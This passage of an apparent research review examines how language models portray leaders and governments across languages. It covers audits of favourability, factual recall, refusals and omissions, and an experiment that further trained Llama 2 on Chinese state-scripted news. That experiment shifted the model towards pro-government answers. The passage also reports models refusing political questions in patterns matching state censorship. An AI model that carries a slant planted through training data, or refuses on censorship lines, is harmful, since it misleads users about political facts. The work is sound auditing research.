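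Only 88 answers, or 7.6 per cent, followed the state's account, and 63 of those were replies to questions phrased in the state's own vocabulary, such as one about how Iran's enemies had exploited an event. No model refused to answer. These results are reassuring about Persian but may not extend to Turkmen or Uyghur. The models could search the web, and Persian has large foreign-funded and exile newsrooms, while Turkmen and Uyghur have far less journalism of that kind.

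### Other audits of world leaders

Several teams have measured how models rate political leaders, mostly to compare models rather than languages. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) scored models' attitudes to a long list of leaders and tested whether each model favoured leaders from its developer's country. It found no such favouritism, including by Alibaba's Qwen towards Chinese leaders or by Mistral towards French ones. The models largely agreed about which leaders to praise and which to criticise.

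*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured the sentiment that models attach to named politicians in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, all among the world's most widely spoken languages. Models attached more positive sentiment to politicians with left-wing libertarian positions and more negative sentiment to those with right-wing authoritarian positions. These differences were more pronounced in the three Western European languages than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models had stronger biases and were more consistent across languages.

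Models seem to portray authoritarian leaders unfavorably in English. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier work that also found models answering in English tended to prefer democratic leaders to authoritarian ones. A Turkmen answer about a president may therefore be judged more favorable than the English one only because the English one is harsh.

An audit can also test for approval of authoritarian rule in general. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States in three ways: questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes, short scenarios in which the model chooses what to do, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics.

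A model's country of origin did not predict its result. When the models answered the questionnaires in their own words, Russia's GigaChat gave authoritarian answers 79 per cent of the time, the American Grok 4.1 Fast and the European EuroLLM 52 per cent, China's DeepSeek V3.2 17 per cent and Russia's YandexGPT 15 per cent. The intervals around these figures are wide. All the models gave far fewer authoritarian answers on the realistic tasks. A short instruction to take an authoritarian line made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, so whoever deploys a model can change its politics more easily than a state newspaper can.

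Einwiller and colleagues wrote every prompt in English, so AuAu would not detect an effect of Turkmen state media that appears mainly when a model answers in Turkmen. They describe another recent audit, by Piedrahita and colleagues, that includes a measure of favourability towards world leaders. They criticise its leader test for capturing associations with political figures rather than authoritarian behaviour, but those associations are what a study of how models portray presidents needs to measure.

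### Auditing a president in Khmer

An audit of one country's leaders in a language such as Khmer would have to change several things in the published designs, the simplest being the number of questions. It would need about 96 prompts about incumbents for a margin of error of ten percentage points, while Waight and colleagues had 18 for most countries. Asking nine questions about each of four current office-holders, in three phrasings, would give 108 prompts.

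New phrasings of a prompt are more useful than repeats of the same one. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 subjects, including immigration and democracy. For each subject, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten intended as neutral, all in the same language. A small classifier learned to tell the passages in favour from those against, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between the two. The main measure needs neither translated answers nor a judge.

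They found that 88 per cent of the variation in where the neutral passages fell came from differences between the ten prompts for the same subject, language and model. This share barely changed when they removed the randomness from the model's output, so the wording of the prompts was responsible. Of the remaining variation, the prompt language accounted for 62 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. Almost all of the language effect depended on the subject, so an auditor cannot measure how warm a model's Khmer answers are in general and subtract that from the warmth of its answers about the prime minister.

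All 11 models received the same translated prompts, and Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of their translations. A paired-language audit has the same problem. If the Khmer version of "dictator" is a milder word than the English one, every model's answers will look kinder in Khmer. The auditor could check for this by having two translators work separately.

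Their method could be applied to a leader by asking a model, in Khmer, for the case for a prime minister, the case against him and a neutral profile. It works only if the model can and will write a real case against him. If the training text contains little criticism in Khmer, the critical passages may be weak, and any measure of where the neutral profile falls between the two cases would then be unreliable.

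Single runs are also unreliable because the same prompt can get a different score when repeated. Gazzetta asked every question twice, and between 4 and 21 per cent of the prompts got a different score the second time, depending on the model and how it searched the web. An auditor with a hundred prompts should therefore run each at least twice and report how often the score changed.

Audits need to count refusals separately in each language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Mistral's model voted yes on 17 per cent of the questions in German and 82 per cent of those it answered in Romansh. But it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, which left about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about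 48 per cent. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9 per cent of the time, so results in a small language are not always erratic.

The judge is the last weak point, since a model that writes poor Khmer may also read it poorly. Random errors by a judge pull a score towards 50 per cent. If the Khmer answer is really the kinder one on 75 per cent of prompts, and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time whichever answer is kinder, the audit will report 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60 per cent. Einwiller and colleagues correct for this kind of error by checking their judge against human labels and using the formula

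true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Here the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), which is 0.75 again. To use it, the auditor needs people who read Khmer to label a sample of the pairs by which answer is more favorable to the named politician, with incumbents and opponents scored separately. The correction depends on the quality of that sample, because with a judge this weak, an error of five points in the judge's measured accuracy moves the corrected score by several points.

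## Checking what models know about leaders and events

A favourability score compares the tone of two answers, so it can't show whether a warm answer is accurate or a neutral one is wrong. To test a model's factual accuracy about a leader, an auditor needs questions with checkable answers.

### One question, four ways to fail

Take the question "Who leads Cambodia's government, and how did he come to power?", put to a model in Khmer. Independent reporting from inside Cambodia is scarce. The government revoked the licence of VOD, one of the last independent newsrooms, in February 2023. Before running the question, the auditor writes down what a good answer should contain:

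1. Hun Manet became prime minister in August 2023.
2. He succeeded his father, Hun Sen, who had governed since 1985.
3. Their party won 120 of the 125 seats in the July 2023 election.
4. The election commission had barred the main opposition group, the Candlelight Party, from that election.
5. In March 2023 a court had sentenced the opposition leader Kem Sokha to 27 years of house arrest.

A model can then fail in four ways.

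| Failure | Example answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Hun Manet's party defeated the Candlelight Party in July 2023." | The Candlelight Party was not on the ballot |
| Omission | "Hun Manet took over from his father in August 2023, after their party won 120 of 125 seats." | Every word is true, but facts 4 and 5 are missing |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss political figures." | The user learns nothing |
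| Outdated fact | "Hun Sen has been prime minister since 1985." | This was true until August 2023 |

None of these five facts depends on tone. "Hun Manet seized power in a military coup" is hostile and false, while a warm profile that dwells on his degree from the American military academy at West Point could include all five.

The auditor marks refusals first, then splits each remaining answer into single claims and marks them true, false or outdated. *SeSE* (2025) gives an example of this, using a biography that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote of Danny Faure, president of Seychelles from 2016 to 2020. Marking claims can't reveal an omission, though. The biography gives the dates of Faure's presidency and adds that he is "recognized for his contributions to Seychelles' stability and sustainable development", but never mentions that he lost the 2020 election to the opposition's candidate. The auditor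 can catch that only with a list of expected facts written beforehand. It also helps to mark the facts an official account would leave out, because two answers can each contain three of five listed facts when only one includes any of the marked ones.

Two rules prevent double counting. The auditor marks a claim that was once true as outdated, not false. If an answer stops in 2022, the auditor marks it outdated once and does not also mark it down for omitting the 2023 election.

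Evaluations should record why a model refused to answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses "refusal" for any answer in which a model declines, including when it lacks the knowledge, and reserves "censorship" for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content. In a data void, "I don't know" may be the best answer available, so it should be counted separately from "I can't discuss this".

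How the auditor counts refusals matters as much for accuracy as for favourability. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 60 correctly scores 50 per cent if refusals count as errors and 83 per cent if the auditor excludes them.

### What models recall, country by country

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test of knowledge about events, covers 22 countries. It draws on the articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 turned these articles into 17,370 questions in English, then translated the questions about non-English-speaking countries, which added 6,076 in 12 other languages. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the nine models' answers, counting refusals as wrong.

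For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some models' training data ended before the latest events, so the team also measured accuracy on only the events before 2023. The gap was still at least 20 points for nine countries. That subset has only 31 English questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the country's result is imprecise, with a margin of error of up to 18 points for any one model.

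Accuracy rose with a country's wealth. The rank correlation with GDP (1 means identical rankings) was 0.73 for questions in English and 0.77 for questions in the countries' own languages. Population made almost no difference. WorldBench, a 2024 test on economic statistics, found much higher error rates for poorer countries, according to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025). The likely reason is that poorer countries appear less often in training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to how often a subject appears in that text and to the size of the model. Nobody has checked the *TiEBe* scores against press freedom, and with only 22 countries its effect would be hard to separate from that of wealth.

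Accuracy depended less on the language of the questions than on the country. For 10 of the 16 non-English-speaking countries, the average difference between English and the local language was under 3 per cent. Accuracy dropped sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The models had answered the same questions better in English, so they contained much of the knowledge missing from their Amharic answers.

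Part of the drop may come from the test itself. DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions into Amharic and graded the Amharic answers, so its weaknesses in the language would lower every model's score. Almeida and colleagues had a person check the grading of 200 random answers, and the person agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 88.5 per cent of them. A random sample of that size would contain one or two Amharic questions, too few to show how well it graded Amharic.

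The list of events also has gaps. The team found 3,843 events for the United States on Wikipedia, 185 for the Democratic Republic of Congo and 65 for Papua New Guinea. The test excluded countries with too few events, and the team lost nearly 4,000 events overall because the cited articles had vanished, had wrong links or blocked automatic copying. An arrest that no accessible outlet reported will not be in such a test, so not knowing about it can't lower a model's score.

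*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) also found that every model tested judged claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South. When the models received the right document along with the claim, accuracy exceeded 98 per cent, so they could interpret the evidence once they had it.

Models may be weak on politics even without a regional gap. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked a sample of general-knowledge facts drawn from GPT-4.1 and found about 75 per cent accurate, although the model scores 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Political facts had the highest error rate, at 27.3 per cent. The paper suggests that the model mirrors the polarised way people talk about politics. Another possible explanation is that political facts, such as who held which office, are easy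 to check. Checkers could mark doubtful claims on other subjects as plausible rather than as errors, but they marked no political claims that way.

In countries with open politics, auditors can test a model's political knowledge without measuring its opinions. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) uses the Wahl-O-Mat, a German public agency's online voter guide, which records how parties answer a list of propositions. A model is given a proposition, a party and an election year, and has to predict whether the party agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The model's own leanings don't affect which answer is correct. The test has 4,788 such positions from 64 parties. This method requires parties that can campaign and an agency that publishes their positions, so an auditor working on Cambodia would have to rely on questions about offices, dates, court cases and election results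 instead.

### Old office-holders and missing context

Checking whether a model's facts are outdated requires an answer key with dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the president of Brazil, with three phrasings of each. For Brazil, the phrasings ask who was most recently elected, who won the latest election, and who is the most recent president. All three have the same answer there, but they would not in Cambodia, where Hun Sen led his party into the July 2023 election and his son took office as prime minister a month later. An auditor who reused the Brazilian phrasings for Cambodia and expected a single answer would mark correct answers as wrong.

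Assistants that can search the web still make this kind of mistake. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, in 14 languages, were about the news in May and June 2025. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope a month after his death, and Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. Copilot also named Francis as pope, even though the same answer gave the date of his death.

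Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent. Accuracy, which included outdated facts, was a significant problem in 20 per cent, and missing context in 14 per cent. Copilot left out context most often, in 23 per cent of its answers, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. Many users want short answers, so an auditor should compare omissions between answers of similar length.

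The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, but this did not mean that they knew more. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero in the year to August 2025, while false information in their answers increased.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across broadcasters, and the share with an accuracy problem from 8 to 40 per cent. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of around nine points, so chance alone would not produce ranges this wide. But some journalists may have graded more strictly than others, and the EBU warns that the study was not designed to compare languages. The broadcasters also have an interest in the findings, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

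The study's languages all come from Europe, North America or the Caucasus, with none from Africa, Central Asia or Southeast Asia. Georgian is probably the closest it comes to a small language. The Georgian broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own site, but most answers relied on English-language summaries. For a question about Georgia's government, that would give the user a foreign account instead of a local one, which could be better or worse depending on the local outlet.

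A correct answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate because they fail on context and judgement.

### Refusals and silences by language

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of refusals and omissions about political figures, analysed 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by a name. It covered 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists in the six official languages of the United Nations.

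A model judge compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. It marked 3.3 per cent as refusals and 8.8 per cent as hallucinations, meaning answers that described someone else. In one, the model Jamba described the political figure Dmitry Pavlov as a boxer. The share of answers with false statements must be much higher, because the judge had instructions to ignore details such as dates and places and check only whether the two texts were vaguely about the same person.

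Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions most often in Russian, and most often when the questions were about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some refusals came from the model itself, and others from separate filters that replace the answer with an error or a fixed message. Noels and colleagues told the two apart by checking for errors and for identical wording across different questions.

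To measure omission, a judge noted whether each answer linked the person to a list of international crimes, or to harming or advancing human rights and the UN's development goals. A model was counted as omitting an accusation or achievement if it left it out when at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned it. GPT-4o left out an accusation of a crime for 9 per cent of the 310 people from a group of developed countries whom most models linked to one. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them.

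This method works badly for the leaders who matter most here. If every model has learned a president's record from the same official text, none will mention a jailed rival, so no consensus forms and the method finds no omission. The results for figures born in China already show signs of this, since the models agreed on an accusation or an achievement for only 9 of 57, compared with 102 of 408 figures born elsewhere in Asia. The panel of models was also mostly Western. A list of facts from court records, election observers or exile media takes longer to prepare but doesn't depend on what the models have learned.

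Counting only refusals can mislead. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent describes a test of six models on seven well-documented facts about the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers and refused 86 per cent of the questions in English. Counting only refusals would make Alice look more open in Russian, while counting only false statements would make it look nearly faultless in English. With seven questions, 86 per cent is six answers, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between the two languages is large. Many Russians have few alternatives because European sanctions and regulation have restricted access to Western models in Russia, according to Euronews (2026).

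*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found a similar combination of failures in Chinese models. On 145 political questions, they refused more often than models from elsewhere and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology can't fully explain it.

Two older studies started much of this work, on models that the companies have since replaced. Zhou and Zhang (2024) asked GPT models the same political questions about the United States and China in English and simplified Chinese. The answers were inconsistent between languages more often on Chinese issues than on American ones, in both content and sentiment. An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is incomplete, slanted or wrong, but not which one. Lim and Röttger's *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* has since compared the same two languages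 and sets of issues across American and Chinese models.

*The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, answered questions about politicians from Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the information, so a lack of available information was not the reason. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, Russian authorities had issued. When it did answer, Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. All the chatbots tended to make more false claims in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer errors, but they also made more in Russian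 and Ukrainian than in English.

Ukrainian had the same problem as Russian, which suggests that state media isn't the only cause, since Ukraine's government does not repeat Moscow's claims. Models' weaker command of both languages could also produce errors.

A newer design separates knowledge from framing by giving the model the facts. In *The Language You Ask In* (2026), a model analysed the same political text with a Russian prompt and with a Ukrainian one. In Russian, it described civil society groups as illegitimate elites who undermined democratic mandates, while in Ukrainian it treated them as legitimate participants in democracy. Both answers drew on the same document, so a gap in knowledge can't easily explain the difference.

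### Six models rate press freedom in 180 countries

Asking a model to rate a country's institutions tests partly its knowledge and partly its tone. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) gave six models the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index. They asked each of its 117 multiple-choice questions about 180 countries, or 21,060 questions per model, putting the country's name in front, as in "In Cameroon, is the broadcast licensing process transparent?"

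The team scored the answers as the index does, from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, and compared the results with the 2024 index. All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did.

| Model | Countries rated below the index | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 |
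| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 |

Across the six models, underrating was greater for freer countries, rising by 2.5 points for each additional ten points on the index. Five of the six also rated their developer's home country more favourably than expected from their usual pattern, and DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above its index score. The results changed little when the team shuffled the answer options for 22 countries, but the team did not try other wordings of the questions.

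Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free countries look worse because their critics can publish. Journalists there write about threats to the press, and this criticism enters the training data, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not examine any training text.

Arithmetic could also produce the pattern. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's scores and the index, and let *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> be how widely each set of scores is spread. The slope of the gap against the index is then

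*r* × (*s*<sub>m</sub> / *s*<sub>i</sub>) − 1.

If the two sets are equally spread and correlate at 0.75, the slope is −0.25, almost exactly what the team found. Any rater who agrees only imperfectly with the experts will tend to pull the extremes towards the middle, whatever the critics in each country have written. The questionnaire may add to this, because the middle option on the Cameroon question is "No opinion", which scores 50 points. A model that knows little about a country and picks that option would make a free country look less free and an unfree one look freer. This pull towards the middle would explain the slope, but not why the models rate countries too low on average.

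The critics hypothesis is also compatible with the finding by Waight and colleagues that models answer more favorably in the languages of unfree countries, because the two studies measure different things. Loaiza and colleagues compare a model's rating with an outside score, and their published prompts are in English. Waight and colleagues compare a model's answers in two languages, with no outside score. Some invented ratings show how both findings can be true.

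| | Index | Model asked in English | Model asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free country | 80 | 62 | 62 |
| Unfree country | 20 | 17 | 30 |

In English, the model underrates the free country by 18 points and the unfree one by 3, as in the rating study. Switching to the local language leaves the free country's rating unchanged and raises the unfree country's by 13 points, as in the paired-language audit.

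The critics hypothesis fits the difference between languages better than it fits the English ratings. Foreign reporters and press freedom groups write critically about Turkmenistan in English, so the lack of criticism from inside the country should affect English answers less than Turkmen ones.

A direct test would be to ask models the 117 questions in both English and the local language for each of the 37 countries in the paired-language audit, or 4,329 questions in each language. If the hypothesis is right, ratings given in Turkmen should be well above those given in English, while ratings of free countries should be about the same in both languages or lower in the local one. The index would also show which language is closer to the experts' view, which a paired-language audit can't do. The auditor should count "No opinion" as a non-answer, not as 50 points, and report how often models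 choose it in each language.

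## Testing whether training data is the cause

Models tend to describe the governments of unfree countries more warmly in the local language than in English, while the difference is small for free countries. Official text in the training data would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. People living under an authoritarian government may write warmly about it even without the influence of state media, and English writing about the same government may be unusually harsh. Companies probably do far less post-training in Tajik than in English, which would leave the Tajik answers closer to the raw web text. A model could also adjust its tone to suit the people likely to ask questions in a given language. Countries with controlled newspapers also differ in wealth and in how much they publish online, and 37 countries are too few to separate all these factors by statistics alone.

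An experiment can separate the effect of training data from other causes by changing the training text and holding everything else constant. Outsiders cannot do this to ChatGPT or Claude, and training many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text would cost too much. Waight and colleagues therefore continued pretraining an existing open model on extra Chinese text.

### Adding Chinese news to Llama 2

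They chose Llama 2 13b, a model with 13 billion parameters whose weights Meta has released. It fits on one graphics processor and can write intelligible Chinese, but its original training text contained very little Chinese, and so almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The team trained three copies, each on a different kind of text:

- Scripted news, meaning articles that newspapers had probably printed on a central directive.
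- Unscripted news from the same pool of 46 party and commercial newspapers, which the state also controls. Each article had a scripted counterpart of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad topic.
- General web pages from the Chinese part of CulturaX, similar in length to the scripted articles. The team first removed any page that shared noticeable wording with state-coordinated media.

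Comparing the first two sets helps separate the effect of the script from the effect of political news in general. The matching is loose because the topics are as broad as "local politics", so two paired articles may describe different events. The team dropped 6,034 scripted articles, mostly because they had no suitable partner, which left 41,517 articles in each set.

Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. There were fewer articles than examples, so the program must have split long articles, repeated some, or both. To save computing time, the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They saved a version of each model after every 6,400 examples. They then gave all these versions, and a copy of Llama 2 with no extra text, the same post-training on 6,706 general instructions, mostly in English, so that the models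 could answer questions.

The researchers asked every version of the model 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the retrained model's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, it picked that model's answer almost 80 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable to China, but less so.

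A win can come from a slight difference in tone, so the team also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own. Scripted news again had the largest effect. After training on all 64,000 examples, the differences between answers could be large.

| Extra text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" (translated from Chinese) |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, a state led by the Communist Party |
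| Unscripted news | No, a "hybrid" that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Single answers can be misleading, though. When the researchers asked whether local elections were fair, the model trained with general web text replied that China had a multi-party system and free voting. The model trained with unscripted news gave a less flattering answer, mentioning that candidates need government approval.

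The result held when the team trained fewer additional weights, and again with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Answers about the other five countries in the test changed much less, so the training did not just make the models' answers more positive across the board.

Scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, smaller in Japanese and smaller still in Korean, and these languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. English answers also became more favourable to China.

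Official portrayals may therefore carry over from larger languages to smaller ones that share their script and vocabulary. Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and has many Russian loanwords, so Russian state media might affect Tajik answers about Russia even if no Tajik outlet repeated it. Khmer, which has its own script, should be less affected. The experiment did not include either language, so this is a guess based on the Chinese pattern.

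### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the referees' reports alongside the paper. Most were enthusiastic, but one referee had two serious objections.

The referee first objected that the result was unsurprising, because models reproduce the biases of their training text, China filters its media, and earlier papers, including those by Zhou and Zhang and by Urman and Makhortykh, had already found political differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that a model uses many of the same weights for every language and that post-training changes those shared weights, so official text in one language might have had little visible effect. They cited research showing that the effects of training a model against toxic output in one language carried over to others. They saw their contribution as measuring the influence and tracing its source. The reply is fair, but the Llama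 experiment measures the influence only under artificial conditions, which the referee's other objection concerned.

Real models learn from enormous mixtures of text, and the referee expected official articles to be a small part of them, alongside neutral and even hostile ones. Llama 2 had instead been given almost nothing but propaganda, so it was no surprise that the model repeated it.

The authors agreed that the experiment could not reproduce commercial training, but defended it by noting that official text makes up a much larger share of the Chinese pages that mention leaders or institutions than of the Chinese web as a whole. They also said that the extra text was varied, because it included unscripted news and general web pages.

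The second point does not answer the objection, because each copy of the model received only one of the three kinds of text. The copy that won almost 80 per cent of its comparisons was trained only on scripted articles after its original pretraining. A fair test of the referee's point would mix scripted articles into ordinary web text at a realistic rate.

Text that a model sees late in training also tends to influence its weights more than text it sees early, and the official articles came last, just before post-training. The authors added this caveat to the paper and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. In the second round of review, the referee asked only for a clearer account of what was new.

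The experiment therefore shows that official news can make a model more favourable to a government, and that scripted news does so more than other news from the same newspapers. It cannot show how much of the gap between GPT-4o's Chinese and English answers comes from official news in its training data.

### Models whose training text is public

Another way to avoid the artificial set-up is to study models whose makers have published their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three such families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, all in English. They sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and used a language model to label whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as stricter migration rules and a larger welfare state.

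The researchers asked the models whether they agreed or disagreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement across 72 versions of the prompt to make the results less dependent on wording. They then compared the models' positions on the eight policies with those in the training text. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

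This design can show very little about cause. Each correlation rests on only eight policies, and the one for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant. More importantly, the four pretraining corpora were nearly identical politically, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. To show that models follow their own training text, researchers need corpora that differ politically, as in the comparison between free and unfree countries.

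The study is more useful for showing when the slant appears. OLMo 3 has published data for each stage of training, and its positions correlated with the pretraining text at about 0.91 before any post-training. After the first stage of post-training, they correlated with that stage's data at 0.96, and their direction had not changed. The post-training text leaned the same way as the web text, but more strongly, so this result doesn't show whether post-training can cancel a slant when its data leans the other way.

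Ceron and colleagues also describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who searched training text for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and found a strong correlation between the stances in those documents and the models' stances. None of this work involves a government controlling the press. The closest precedent is Yang and Roberts's older test on word embeddings, in which training them on a different encyclopedia changed which headlines a program rated as positive.

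### Checking the cross-country pattern

The Llama experiment covers one language, so the claim about 37 countries depends on ruling out other explanations for the correlation. Waight and colleagues ran many checks, some more convincing than others.

English-language text might be unusually favourable to free countries and critical of unfree ones, which would create the pattern even if Turkmen or Swedish text contributed nothing. The team therefore repeated the comparison on a random 30 per cent of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese. They expected Chinese to be a hard test because China's state media also defends other authoritarian governments, which would make the Chinese answers more favourable to them. The pattern held in every case except Claude 3 Sonnet with the Chinese baseline.

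The comparison with Spanish rules out a peculiarity of English, but not a difference between how people inside and outside Turkmenistan write about the country. Most Spanish writing about Turkmenistan also comes from abroad, often from the same international news agencies. The comparison therefore can't show whether the Turkmen answers are too favorable or the English and Spanish ones too critical.

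Models might also give warmer answers about everything in some languages. To test this, the researchers asked 16 questions about the United States and 14 about China in each of the 37 languages. In general, answers about these two countries did not become warmer as press freedom fell, so a language's general warmth can't explain the main result. Answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. Friendly coverage of China in those countries' newspapers would explain that, but so would many other ties those countries have with China.

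One model, GPT-4o, showed a hint of general warmth. A referee noticed that its answers about American politics were more favourable in Chinese than in English. The authors replied that results for the United States and Britain centred on 50 per cent across all four models, and that the comparison between countries was what mattered. Someone auditing a single model would therefore do better to compare its score for the home country with its score for an unrelated country than with 50 per cent.

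Mistakes by the model judge are a smaller concern. Random mistakes would weaken the pattern, so mistakes could create it only if they favoured local answers specifically in unfree countries. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers hardly changed the results, and neither did using the GPT models' probabilities for each verdict instead of the verdicts themselves. Claude's scores were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the local language, as expected if it reads Tajik less well than English. However, the correction against human labels covered only the audit about China, so it does not directly show how well the judge reads Tajik or Turkmen.

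The results could also depend on how press freedom is measured, because Reporters Without Borders' scores partly reflect the opinions of the people who fill in its questionnaires. The team therefore tried five measures from Varieties of Democracy, a dataset that rates countries' political systems. These included how often governments block political content online and how far the media can deliver a single political doctrine. The results were similar for all five, although weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. That capacity can be low even where the press is not very free, as in Haiti.

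None of these checks accounts for how much text each language has. Several languages of countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have little web text, and that scarcity might produce the warm answers. The 37 countries provide some evidence against this. Estonian and Lithuanian are also small languages, yet they belong to the group with the freest press, where the pattern of warmer local answers did not appear. Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese are large languages of countries with little press freedom. Adding each language's page count in FineWeb-2 to the analysis would show how much of the correlation with press freedom remains.

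### Explanations that remain open

It is much harder to rule out that models reflect what people in these countries think. The general web pages in the Llama experiment are the closest thing to a test of this. Training on them made the model more favourable to China even though the researchers had removed pages with official wording, so some of the favourable tone in Chinese text does not come from copied scripts. Scripted news shifted the model more, which suggests that official text has an effect beyond that of the general tone of the Chinese web.

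The comparison is weak evidence about opinion, though, because the researchers matched the web pages to the news articles by length and not by subject, and most Chinese web pages have nothing to do with politics. Posts about national leaders by ordinary people would be a better test, but still an imperfect one, because censors delete critical posts and frightened people do not write them. The remaining posts mix sincere approval, caution and official influence, and no method of sorting the text will fully separate them. Writing by speakers who live abroad would help, but emigrants often differ politically from the people who stayed.

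Having little or no post-training in small languages probably makes the effect larger. The main Llama experiment resembled this situation, because the questions were in Chinese but the 6,706 post-training instructions were mostly in English. When the team translated the instructions into Chinese, the gap between the retrained models and the base model shrank for all three kinds of text.

But limited post-training can explain the pattern only in combination with the training text. Estonian presumably gets less post-training than Turkish or Vietnamese, yet the answers about Estonia were not unusually warm. Post-training in one language can also affect others. Ceron and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found that steering a model's politics in one language also shifted it in others. Auditing an open model in a small language before and after post-training would show how much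 each stage contributes.

A company's own choices can outweigh any of this. The team compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with GPT-4o on the same questions in the same language. R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the prompts, in both Chinese and English. R1 was also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Germany and Britain. GPT-4o also judged the answers, but a preference for its own would not have produced opposite results for the two groups of countries.

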